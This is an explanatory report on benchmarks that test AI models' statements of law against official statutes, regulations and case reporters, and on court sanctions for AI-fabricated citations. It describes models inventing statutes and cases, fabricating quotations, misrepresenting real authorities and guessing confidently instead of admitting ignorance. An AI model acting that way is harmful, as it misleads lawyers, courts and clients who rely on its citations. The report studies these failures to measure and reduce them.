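# Measuring how accurately AI states the law: tests against official statutes, regulations and standards

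## What counts as the official text, and how an answer is compared with it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer questions about the law for lawyers, students and the general public. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) cites a Thomson Reuters survey in which the use of such tools in legal practice rose from 14 percent in 2024 to 26 percent in 2025, with legal research among the most common tasks. Many of the questions have a checkable answer because a legislature, ministry or standards body has published the rule in fixed wording. Measuring how accurately an AI system states the law means comparing its answer with that wording.

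Comparing an answer with the official text is difficult because governments publish several copies of the same law, which differ in legal standing and sometimes in wording. Laws also change, and an answer can give the right section number but still get the rule wrong.

### Kinds of legal source

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, which is Congress in the United States and a parliament in most other countries. A regulation is a rule that a government department or agency makes under a power given by a statute. (In the European Union, however, a regulation is itself a law of the Union.) For example, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988, or WARN Act, is a US statute that obliges employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' written notice before a plant closing or a mass layoff. Section 2107 of the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor* (2022) directs the Secretary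 of Labor to make the regulations needed to carry out the Act, including regulations on how employers may serve the notice.

Technical standards set common specifications, definitions or test methods for products and processes. Private bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write most of them and often charge for the text. A standard is voluntary until a law, a regulation or a contract makes it compulsory. US policy, set out in the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-119, encourages agencies to use such standards and minimize their reliance on standards written only for the government.

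A judicial decision is a court's ruling on a dispute, usually with its reasons. Courts interpret statutes and regulations in their decisions, and in common-law countries such as the United States and England, the rulings of higher courts bind lower ones. Judicial decisions also have an official text. According to the Supreme Court of the United States' *Bound Volumes* page, only the printed volumes contain the final opinions, and the printed version controls wherever another copy differs.

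### The official text and its copies

The official text of a law, regulation or standard is the wording issued by the body with authority to issue it. A US federal statute is first published as a "slip law", a pamphlet containing only that law, and then in the *Statutes at Large*, which collects laws in date order. The Congressional Research Service's *From Slip Law to United States Code* describes both as "essentially frozen in their respective times". The 1988 volume still has the WARN Act as Congress passed it that year. Congress amended the Act's notice section in 1998 and 2014, so a reader using these sources has to combine three laws to get the current wording.

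A consolidated text is a law's wording with all amendments up to a stated date included. Its legal force varies from place to place, and in the United States it varies even within the United States Code, which arranges federal statutes by subject into 54 titles. Congress has enacted 27 of these as laws in their own right, known as positive law titles. According to *Positive Law Codification*, a guide from the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, the House of Representatives office that edits the Code, the wording of those 27 is "legal evidence" of the law. The other titles are editorial compilations and are only prima facie evidence. A court accepts their wording unless someone shows that the underlying statute differs, in which case the *Statutes at Large* prevail. Title 29, which contains the WARN Act, is one of these compilations.

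The U.S. Congress' *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* has an exception for natural disasters. In the Code, it begins "No notice under this chapter shall be required", while in a government compilation of the Act, the same sentence begins "No notice under this Act". The Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Detailed Guide to the United States Code Content and Features* calls such a change a "translation". The Act became a chapter of title 29, so the editors adjusted the reference. The change doesn't affect anyone's rights, but a program that compares the two copies character by character will report a misquotation. The copy with Congress's own phrase also carries a notice that it is not an official version. Whoever builds a test therefore has to decide which wording counts, or accept both.

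The Congressional Research Service calls the Code, as a general rule, an unofficial restatement of the *Statutes at Large*, while the Office of the Law Revision Counsel says it "is not an unofficial version of the law". The two offices disagree about the label but agree on which text prevails in a conflict. They would also agree that the commercial editions rank lower. Thomson Reuters publishes the *United States Code Annotated* and LexisNexis the *United States Code Service*, each with notes on court decisions. The research service advises readers to check both against an official publication.

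Under the rules in the eCFR's *Code of Federal Regulations*, the government updates each book of the official Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) at least once a year, in stages, up to a stated "as of" date. The eCFR is an unofficial web version that the same offices update daily. According to the eCFR site, people who rely on it for legal research should verify their results against the official CFR, the daily *Federal Register* and a list of the sections that have changed since the official edition. The eCFR's editors also keep a public list of processing errors. A tester can therefore use an official text that may be months old or a current text without official standing, and needs the *Federal Register* to update the first or verify the second.

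The European Union distinguishes more sharply between official and unofficial texts. The electronic *Official Journal* has been the authentic, legally binding publication since July 2013, according to EUR-Lex's *Publication of the Official Journal*. EUR-Lex, the Union's legal website, also offers consolidated versions of amended acts, which most readers will find far easier to use, but it states that these "have no legal effect". The date at the head of each consolidated version is also easy to misread, because it is the day the latest amendment in that version becomes applicable, not necessarily the day the version was published or checked.

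The Department of Justice Canada has treated its online consolidations as official since June 2009, so people can use them as evidence, but the original or amending act prevails if a consolidation is inconsistent with it. Germany has no public, legally authoritative, machine-readable database of past consolidated statutes, so Prior and colleagues built their test of German law on buzer.de, a private website with unofficial consolidations. Their answer key, meaning the answers the test treats as correct, is therefore based on a copy without legal standing, though this does not make the answers wrong.

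### Reading a citation

The exception for natural disasters is at 29 U.S.C. § 2102(b)(2)(B). Here 29 is the title, "U.S.C." is the United States Code, and 2102 is the section, the Code's basic unit. Subsection (b) covers shorter notice periods, (2) is a paragraph within it, and (B) is a subparagraph. Some provisions have more levels. One test for a mass layoff, that at least 33 percent of the employees lose their jobs, is at § 2101(a)(3)(B)(i)(I), where (i) is a clause and (I) is a subclause.

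A pinpoint citation identifies the exact place relied on, and a single letter in it can matter. In section 3(b)(2) of the WARN Act, subparagraph (A) allows a closing before the 60 days are over if it results from business circumstances that the employer could not reasonably foresee. Subparagraph (B) covers floods, earthquakes and, in wording unchanged since 1988, "the drought currently ravaging the farmlands of the United States". Because the U.S. Code's editors renumbered the Act's sections, a fair answer key accepts subparagraph (B) cited either by its Code number or as section 3(b)(2)(B) of the Act.

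Other systems have their own citation forms. "1 CFR 10.2" means title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, part 10, section 2. German lawyers cite down to the numbered sentence.

### Three test conditions

A model's score depends heavily on what material it can use. In some tests, it receives only the question and perhaps a date, so every citation has to come from its training. In others, the testers put the relevant provisions in the prompt. In still others, the model gets a search tool and has to find the provisions itself.

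*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) used all three conditions on questions drawn from the decisions of Thai courts. On the full set of 1,670 questions, Muse Glimmer 30B, a model whose weights anyone can download, scored 3.34 out of 10 from memory ("closed book" on the public leaderboard), 5.75 with the court's sections supplied ("handout") and 4.94 with the search tool ("open book"). The 2.41-point gain from supplying the text is roughly the effect of not knowing the statutes. The model scored 0.81 points lower when it had to search for the text than when it was given it, because its searching was imperfect. The remaining 4.25 points have to do with applying the law to the facts.

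Stronger models' scores drop less when they answer without the text. On the November 2026 leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished questions, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 from memory and 7.78 with search. Six of the 33 models did worse with the search tool than without it, and four of those six never called it.

"With search" covers several arrangements. In retrieval, often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches source text and gives it to the model before it answers. In an open web search, the model chooses from the pages it finds. Prior and colleagues compared both with answers from memory on 312 questions about German statutes, using ChatGPT-5.1 and 5.2, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude 4.5 Opus and DeepSeek v3.2. Retrieval limited to provisions in force on the date of the facts improved results on every type of question, while the gains from web search were unstable. A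 score "with search" therefore depends on the collection of source texts and the search software as well as the model.

### Precision, recall and the LLM judge

Suppose a test contains this invented question: *In March 2026 a river floods a factory with 200 full-time workers. May the owner close it for good at once, and whom must the owner notify?* The answer key lists four provisions:

- § 2101(a)(2), which defines a plant closing
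- § 2102(a), the 60-day rule, which also names the recipients of the notice
- § 2102(b)(2)(B), the exception for natural disasters
- § 2102(b)(3), which requires an employer relying on subsection (b) to give as much notice as is practicable

A model cites five provisions. Three are in the answer key (the definition, the 60-day rule and the disaster exception) and two are not (§ 2103 and § 2104). The model also misses a fourth provision in the key, § 2102(b)(3).

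Precision is the share of what a system returned that is right, here 3 of 5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of what it should have returned that it did return, 3 of 4, or 0.75. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't score well by citing everything. A model that listed 40 provisions, including all four correct ones, would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average would be 0.55, but the F1 would be 0.18.

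The results depend heavily on how finely the test counts citations. If it counts whole sections, the answer key contains only § 2101 and § 2102, and the model has cited both along with two extras. Precision is now 0.50 and recall is 1.00. F1 is still 0.67, but the scores no longer show that the model missed a duty. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compare the sections that a model cites with those the court relied on, leaving out sections that the court mentioned only as background. With the search tool, all 13 proprietary models on their leaderboard had higher recall than precision. They found most of the court's sections but also cited many others. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open-weight model, had higher precision (0.64) than recall (0.46).

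A simple program can match section numbers but cannot check whether a paragraph of reasoning states a rule correctly. Expert graders are slow and expensive, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or checks another model's answer. The Thai study used three (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro) and took the median of their marks. Each judge applied the Thai Bar Council's marking scheme, which runs from 0 to 10 and gives at most 4 points to an answer with the wrong verdict. LLM judges can make mistakes, such as favouring long answers, so Prior and colleagues checked theirs against human experts' ratings.

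### Six ways an answer can fail

The question about the flooded factory can go wrong in six distinct ways.

| Failure | The faulty answer | The official text |
|---|---|---|
| No such authority (fabricated authority) | Cites 29 U.S.C. § 2112 as the rule on floods | The chapter ends at § 2109 |
| Wrong words (misquotation) | Attributes the quotation "an act of God excuses notice" to § 2102(b)(2)(B) | The phrase does not appear; the provision has "any form of natural disaster" |
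| Wrong version | Sends the state's copy of the notice to the unit created under the Job Training Partnership Act | Congress replaced that wording in 1998 |
| Unfaithful paraphrase | Excuses notice after any event outside the owner's control | The exception is for natural disasters; unforeseeable business circumstances only shorten the notice period |
| No support (misrepresentation) | States the disaster exception correctly but cites § 2103 for it | § 2103 covers temporary facilities, completed projects, strikes and lockouts |
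| Something missing | Stops at the disaster exception | § 2102(b)(3) adds the duty to give as much notice as is practicable, with brief reasons |

Each kind of failure needs its own score, because an answer can pass one test and fail another. The answer with the outdated recipient may cite a real section and exactly quote an earlier version of it. The answer that relies on § 2103 states the law correctly but would send a reader to the wrong page.

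In one case from Akarajaradwong and colleagues' collection, a woman insured under Thailand's Social Security Act died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed the old-age lump sum. The 1999 text of section 77 *quater*, which governed the case, did not include siblings among the heirs, but the 2015 text added them. A model rejected the claim, as the court had, when given the 1999 text, but allowed it when given the 2015 text. Both answers rest on the same section, so checking the section number alone cannot distinguish them.

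On average, across the study's 428 questions where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, 13 open-weight models lost 0.45 points out of 10 when they read the current text instead of the text in force at the relevant time. Their citation F1, which has a maximum of 1, fell by 0.04. The two drops are about equal as a share of their scales, so they give little support to Akarajaradwong and colleagues' reading that citation scores overlook the error. The same study has better evidence that the judges' marks depended mostly on things other than the list of citations. Among answers by the same model using the search tool, citation F1 explained 13 percent of the variation in the marks, and it explained 5 percent when the court's sections were supplied.

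A checker has to start by establishing that the cited authority exists, because nobody can compare a quotation, a version or a paraphrase with a section that was never enacted.

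## Does the cited authority exist? How often models invent law

A fabricated authority is a cited case, statute, section or rule that does not exist. Most studies report a broader "hallucination rate", which can also include misquotations, outdated law and real cases cited for points they do not support. Published rates range from zero to almost 99 percent, partly because researchers count different things.

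### The definition and its hard cases

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives "Article 1300 of the Civil Code" as an example of a fabricated source, because China's Civil Code has only 1,260 articles. It classifies a citation to the wrong paragraph of the right article separately. If an answer cites paragraph 2 of Article 142 for a rule that is in paragraph 1, the authority exists and only the pinpoint citation is wrong. Paragraph 9 of a two-paragraph article would be an invention, but a program that checks only article numbers would not detect it.

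A repealed section was once law, so an answer that relies on it has the wrong version rather than a fabricated authority. Studies don't always separate these errors. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), a test of three models on Saudi and EU data protection law, reports some of its highest fabrication rates on questions about repealed articles, for which the models made up content.

American case citations are harder to classify because each has several parts that must agree. The citation *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993) refers to a case the Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit decided in 1993. The decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series, and the passage relied on is on page 767. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) count a citation as hallucinated because its parts disagree. A model cited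 "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" at 995 F.2d 348, but the case printed there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

A citation that matches no real case is fabricated if the court it names decided no such case that year. If the court did decide the case, the model has cited a real case with the wrong number. Lawyers made similar errors long before chatbots. In briefs filed before 2022, Liu and colleagues found "216 F.3d 659" where the writer meant 276 F.3d 659, and "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. A reader can identify both cases from the rest of the citation. These examples suggest allowing for one error and checking whether the remaining parts identify a single real authority. If they do, the citation is wrong but the authority is not fabricated. Liu and colleagues' rule makes no such allowance, so it counts a model's typo the same as an invented case.

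The checker also needs a complete list of existing law. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checks the same AI-written texts against two copies of one national legal registry, made ten weeks apart. With the earlier copy, from May 2026, 15 to 21 percent of citations appeared hallucinated. With the later copy, the figure was 0.1 to 1.1 percent, and the four systems ranked in a different order. Since the texts were identical, nearly all the "invented" provisions must have been real ones missing from the earlier copy.

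### *Large Legal Fictions* and the consistency test

The best-known early measurement comes from *Large Legal Fictions*, which Matthew Dahl, Varun Magesh, Mirac Suzgun and Daniel Ho published in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* in 2024. They asked publicly available models questions about US federal court cases. Hallucination rates ranged from 58 percent for ChatGPT-4 to 88 percent for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). Writers on AI and law still quote these figures, although newer models replaced both long ago.

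The figures include misrepresentations of real cases as well as invented cases. For example, one task gave the model the citation and year of a real case and asked for its central holding, the main point of law that the court decided.

Dahl and colleagues graded the holdings by comparing two answers from the same model, rather than using an answer key, and recorded a hallucination if the answers were inconsistent. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, but this self-consistency method misses errors that appear in both answers, so it gives a lower bound on the error rate.

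Liu and colleagues' later work shows how much the method missed. They selected one response for each of 300 cases, favouring responses that had passed the consistency test. Of these, 115 had passed and 185 had failed. They checked all 300 by hand in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' subscription legal database. Only 42 were free of error, so at least 73 of the 115 that had passed contained errors.

### Eight generations of ChatGPT

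Liu and colleagues also tested whether newer models invent fewer cases by running the same 92 prompts through eight generations of ChatGPT, from the first GPT-3.5 model to GPT-5.1. Each was the default model for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025, so these are the models people without a lawyer were likely to use.

The researchers worked backwards from real court filings that contained invented citations to prompts that could have produced them. One prompt asks for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation to deny a plaintiff a fee waiver. The prompt describes the plaintiff's household finances, lists the grounds for objecting and tells the model to cite relevant cases.

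The resulting documents contained over 8,000 case citations. Liu and colleagues checked them in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions. Checking CourtListener alone would have flagged many real citations as invented, because it lacked about a tenth of the real citations in the older briefs they collected.

Early GPT-3.5 models had a hallucination rate of around 25 percent. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for the GPT-4o releases of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, which is still far below the GPT-3.5 rate. A bootstrap test, which resamples the data to estimate how much a result could vary by chance, gave p = 0.001 for the difference between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues conclude that the rates no longer fall consistently from one generation to the next. Some rise is likely when the best earlier model is chosen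 as the baseline, but a fivefold rise is too large for that choice alone to explain.

The more citations a document contains, the more likely it is that at least one is invented. If each citation has a chance *r* of being invented, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one invented citation among *n* is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For ten citations, that is about 12 percent at the lowest GPT-4o rate and 49 percent at the GPT-5.1 rate. Errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower both figures.

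Liu and colleagues call their rates a conservative lower bound because they counted only cases that do not exist and names that do not match the cited volume and page. Their check misses real cases cited for propositions they do not support, altered quotations and wrong pinpoint pages. The 6.57 percent rate is therefore too low as a measure of all citation errors. It may still slightly overstate the share of fabricated authorities, because it includes real cases cited with a wrong volume or page number.

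### Why precedents have a higher error rate than statutes

The ChatGPT experiment covered only cases. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) measured cases and statutes in the same answers. GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024 and 2025, each answered 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams. They answered each question under three prompts: one with the question alone, one that added sample answers, and one that added both sample answers and the relevant statutes. A law school graduate checked every law and precedent mentioned in the 189 answers.

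Of 2,575 mentions of laws, 14.8 percent were wrong, as were 66.9 percent of 441 mentions of precedents. A graduate marked a mention as wrong if its name or number did not match a real law or precedent, or if a quotation contradicted its source, so both figures include some misquotations.

Choi and colleagues infer that the models recall precedents less reliably than statutes. Numbering probably matters too. The articles of a code run in a mostly unbroken series, so a guessed article number will usually belong to a real article, while a wrong date or docket number for a judgment will usually match nothing. The same gap in knowledge therefore tends to make a model misrepresent a real article when citing a statute, but invent an authority when citing a case.

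Results from Colombia fit this explanation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports on 5,140 numbered citations by 15 models. Only 1.6 percent of the citations were to provisions that do not exist, but 45.2 percent were to real provisions that did not support the claim, an error that existence checks alone would miss.

A third of the answers in the Japanese study came from prompts that supplied the relevant statutes, which probably lowered the error rate for laws. The pooled rates also mostly describe o3, which produced 60 percent of all the mentions and 80 percent of the errors. When the prompt contained only the question, 34.7 percent of o3's mentions were wrong, against 11.7 percent for the older GPT-4o. Yet o3 also wrote better answers, averaging 29.8 points out of 100 to GPT-4o's 16.2, and cited more than six times as much law.

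### Stricter and broader tests

Other benchmarks test more than whether the cited authority exists. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models released between August and December 2025 in three-turn conversations. The legal questions came from bar exams and an earlier test of legal research tools, and the prompt asked for precise citations, including pinpoints. The researchers sampled up to 1,500 claims per model, and an LLM judge with web access checked each one.

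The judge required every detail in a citation to match a real record, including the parties and their order, the volume, the first page, the pinpoint, the court and the year. The judge could not correct typing errors. If any detail was wrong or could not be confirmed, the reference failed and the whole claim counted as a hallucination. If the reference passed, the source also had to support every part of the claim.

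Without web search, rates on the legal questions ranged from 33.5 percent for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on to 77.3 percent for GPT-5-nano. Claude Opus 4.5 was at 44.8 percent. These figures count both references that do not match a real source and real sources that do not support the claim, so they do not give a separate fabrication rate.

A strict rule also rejects some good citations. In one case, the judge found the opinion in *Chapa v. U.S. Dep't of Justice* but rejected the reference because it could not confirm the volume and page. A human annotator found the citation correct. Across 100 sampled legal claims, the annotator agreed with the judge on 94 percent of references and 86 percent of decisions about content.

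LexAgentHallu is broader still. It uses 3,414 questions of Chinese law to test agents, which are models that plan their work and call search tools over several steps. Zhou and colleagues sort errors into two layers. The substantive layer has four categories of legal error: authority, doctrine, procedure, and the application of law to facts. The agent-procedural layer covers failures in planning and reasoning, memory, and tool use. These seven categories divide into 27 kinds of error. The authority category includes fabricating a source and getting the rank of sources wrong, such as letting a local regulation override a national statute.

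The best of 18 configurations, Gemini 3.1 Pro in an agent framework called ReAct, made at least one error on 89.0 percent of questions, and the worst, a small Qwen model, did so on 98.7 percent. Both had a tool that returns the exact text of an article. These percentages count any of the 27 kinds of error, whether in the agent's working or its answer. The questions were also unusually hard, because Zhou and colleagues kept closed-ended ones only if six other models had failed them on all four attempts. The benchmark shows that a search tool does not make legal reasoning sound, but these percentages are weak evidence of how often agents invent law.

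### Will better models end the problem?

Many people expect invented citations to disappear as models improve. They argue that each generation invents less, that a capable model will admit when it does not know, that search will fill the gaps in its memory, and that training can remove the remaining fabrications. Some evidence supports each of these claims.

Newer models invent less when they cite statutes from memory. On Akarajaradwong and colleagues' leaderboard of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 Thai sections it cited, while the weakest model invented 53.0 percent. Better knowledge of the law also reduces other errors. In the Colombian test, 90.3 percent of GPT-5.4's citations were correct, against 23.1 percent for Nemotron 49B. Invented statutes may therefore already be rare for the strongest models in some legal systems. The results for case law, such as those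 for GPT-5.1 and o3, are less encouraging, but those models are a year or more old. The tests of case citations described above include no models released after late 2025, so they don't show how often the best current models invent cases.

The benefit is also uneven across legal systems. In both English and Arabic, the three models in the Saudi test were nearly perfect on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation but fabricated most of their citations to the Saudi law. The gap therefore lies in the models' knowledge of the Saudi statute, not in the language.

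The evidence that models will admit ignorance is weaker. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and some real but obscure. The models often declined to answer about the invented items but tended to guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure item leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to make a guess worthwhile. A little-known court decision is in much the same position. Models' stated confidence doesn't reliably identify fabrications either, since 91 percent of those in the Saudi test came with a confidence of 0.8 or higher. Reasoning seems to help some models. GPT-5.2 declined to answer significantly more often with reasoning, especially on obscure items.

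Search is the most effective way to stop models inventing sources, provided they use it. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models on the Thai leaderboard invented no sections or almost none, while some small models that seldom or never called the tool kept inventing them. Fan and colleagues report separate figures for research papers, where web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's failed references from 38.6 to 7.0 percent and its unsupported content from 83.9 to 29.5 percent, a smaller proportional drop. On their legal questions, search lowered Opus 4.5's combined rate from 44.8 to 33.0 percent but barely changed GPT-5.2's, which was 33.5 percent without search and 35.6 percent with it.

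A research system can also fail to stop models from inventing law. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models wrote judgments for a Polish qualifying exam using a full legal research pipeline. They still cited statutes that do not exist, and every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions.

Developers can also train against fabrication directly. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a reward for citing real statutes. Software extracts the name, number and content of each statute that the model cites, finds the real statute with the most similar content, and checks whether the two are consistent. The reward is the share of citations that pass:

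reward = citations that match a real statute ÷ all statute citations

Used alone, the reward would favour safe citations over useful ones, because a model that cites one real but irrelevant statute earns 1.0, while a model that cites ten statutes, nine of them real, earns 0.9. Developers therefore need to pair it with a reward for relevance. They also need a complete and current collection of statutes to check citations against. With a collection as patchy as the registry copy of May 2026, training would penalize a model for citing real statutes that the collection lacks.

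A falling rate would not necessarily mean fewer invented authorities, because the number also depends on how many authorities people cite. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document and cite less familiar cases. Other decisions had cited the typical case from GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, but the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. Obscure cases take longer to verify and are more often missing from free databases. If AI also makes filings cheaper to write, people will probably file more of them.

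The number of known incidents is rising. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of court matters involving AI hallucinations that had 2,203 entries, more than half of them (1,264) from 2026. The tracker can't show how often models invent law, since the count also grows when more people use AI and when judges and opponents check more carefully.

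## What courts have done about fabricated citations

Decisions on invented citations often cite *Mata v. Avianca*, which Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan decided on June 22, 2023. A few courts had met the problem earlier. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions, lists a Western Australian appeal from May 2023 in which a man without a lawyer relied on authorities that the court called fictitious. Castel's opinion is more useful because it traces the invented cases from the first prompt to the penalty.

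### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because it was filed after the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and they needed legal authority to support that argument.

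Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had only limited access to federal cases through the service his firm used, and the firm had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account. He tried ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". According to Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, his first prompt told the chatbot to argue that bankruptcy extended the time limit, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT invented them. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, who had checked the filing's style but read none of the cases, signed it under penalty of perjury and submitted it on March 1.

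Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cited cases. Castel's own search also failed, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, began as a claim over a man's death and turned into a claim by another man who had been denied a seat on an overbooked flight. Its docket number and its place in the *Federal Reporter* belonged to other cases. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly issued it confirmed it was not authentic. The fake opinion also cited real decisions and attributed words to some of them that they do not contain.

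Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it, but he did not tell the court. LoDuca got extra time by claiming to be on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. Schwartz did not admit using ChatGPT until May 25, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to show why he should not face sanctions.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to send his opinion to Mata and to each judge named as the author of an invented decision. The rule he applied limits a sanction to what is needed to deter a repetition. He ordered no training because the firm had already arranged some, and he awarded Avianca no legal fees because it had not asked for any. He wrote that the record would look "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done after Avianca's brief or his April orders.

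### The powers courts use

Castel applied Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, a lawyer or self-represented party who files a paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. Castel held that a fake opinion is not existing law.

What a court must find before imposing sanctions under Rule 11 depends on who raises the problem. If the opposing party asks for sanctions, the filer gets 21 days to withdraw the filing, and after that the court need only find that it was objectively unreasonable. If the court acts on its own, as Castel did, the appeals court above him requires subjective bad faith, so sloppy research would not have been enough. Castel found bad faith in the lawyers' false statements and in what he called conscious avoidance, meaning that they suspected the truth and took care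 not to confirm it.

Castel relied in the alternative on the court's inherent power to discipline the people who appear before it, which a court can use without relying on a specific rule. Sanctions under that power also require bad faith. Appeals courts have their own rule against frivolous appeals, Rule 38 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. A Sixth Circuit panel used it in *Whiting v. City of Athens* against two Tennessee lawyers responsible for more than 24 fake citations, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* (2026).

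Orders for costs can exceed the fine. In *Lewis v. Eagle County Government*, which Charlotin lists, a federal court in Colorado fined the filer $3,000 and later added $25,000 in costs. In England, a court can use a wasted costs order to make a lawyer pay for expense that the lawyer's improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct has caused another party. Because negligence is enough, the court can order payment without deciding what the lawyer knew.

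Courts can also strike out a filing, dismiss a case or report a lawyer to the professional regulator. According to the High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a lawyer who puts false material before a court, knowing it is false or not honestly believing it to be true, may be in contempt, which carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Doing so deliberately to interfere with justice is a crime with a maximum sentence of life in prison, and the court can refer the matter to the police. The judges expected such referrals to be extremely rare. They also thought that public criticism alone would seldom be enough and that a report to the regulator would usually be appropriate.

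### Real cases with invented quotations

While *Mata* mainly involved nonexistent cases, most of the cases cited in the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025) were real. However, 21 of the 23 quotations from cases in the plaintiff's opening brief were fabricated. One was a two-sentence passage on summary judgment, attributed to a decision that never mentions summary judgment. The lawyer had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and told the court he had not known AI could invent authorities.

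The judges wrote that they could have struck out the brief or dismissed the appeal. They decided the appeal on the merits because the client had apparently known nothing of the fabrications and the defendants had answered her arguments. They ordered the lawyer to pay the court $10,000 and had a copy of the opinion sent to the State Bar. Nine quotations out of ten in the brief were false, but the defendants' lawyers had written a full response without alerting the court, and they seem to have learned of the fake quotations from the court's order. For that reason, the judges awarded them nothing.

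In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit considered a brief that cited only real authorities but misrepresented their contents. A court-appointed lawyer appealing a drug offender's sentence had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, and then worked on the resulting draft for six hours. The brief attributed one quotation to the official commentary to the federal Sentencing Guidelines and one to each of two earlier decisions. None of the three quotations appears in the source cited, and the judges found nothing similar elsewhere. The brief also claimed that one of the decisions had reversed a sentence increase, when it had upheld the increase.

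The judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They removed the lawyer from the case, refused him payment, ordered new briefs and sent their opinion to the court's chief judge to consider discipline. They held that citing real authorities did not excuse him, because he had still given the court false quotations and misleading arguments.

*Ayinde* involved a misstated statute as well as invented cases. The claimant wanted the London Borough of Haringey to house him while it reviewed its decision on his homelessness. His barrister wrote that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to provide accommodation during such a review. Under the official text, the authority "may" do so, which is a power rather than a duty. The barrister also cited five cases that do not exist. The reference number for one belongs to a real decision about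 a charity's business rates.

The council's solicitor pointed out both problems. The barrister drafted the reply, which called the citation errors "cosmetic". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each and required a referral to their regulators. She denied using AI for her research but later accepted that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realizing what they were. The judge could not determine whether she had used AI and did not need to, because the orders were based on putting false cases before the court.

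In June 2026, Judge Sharion Aycock in Mississippi faulted lawyers on both sides of *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over a lawyer's fees. The Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (2026) reports that one out-of-state lawyer on each side had used AI without checking its output, and that the local lawyers working with them had failed to review the papers. The city's out-of-state lawyer was a partner in a firm whose policy required independent checks. Aycock found that the lawyer had also known the software was not designed for Mississippi case law.

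Aycock removed all four lawyers. The two from out of state lost permission to appear in the district for two years. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reports fines ranging from $1,000 to $3,500. The fines were smaller than in *Noland*, but the removals left both clients without their legal teams.

Invented statutes reach courts less often than invented cases. Of 50 entries in Charlotin's database dated November 4 to 18, 2025, 39 record invented case law and four record an invented "legal norm", his term for a statute or other rule. This fits the higher error rate that Choi and colleagues measured for precedents, although people filing court papers may also cite more cases than statutes. In *Small Moves Canada Inc. v. Garner*, decided in November 2025, a British Columbia tribunal found that the "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions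 Act" does not exist and declined to consider the fraud claims based on it. Charlotin records no fine in that case.

### Judges' own errors and new filing rules

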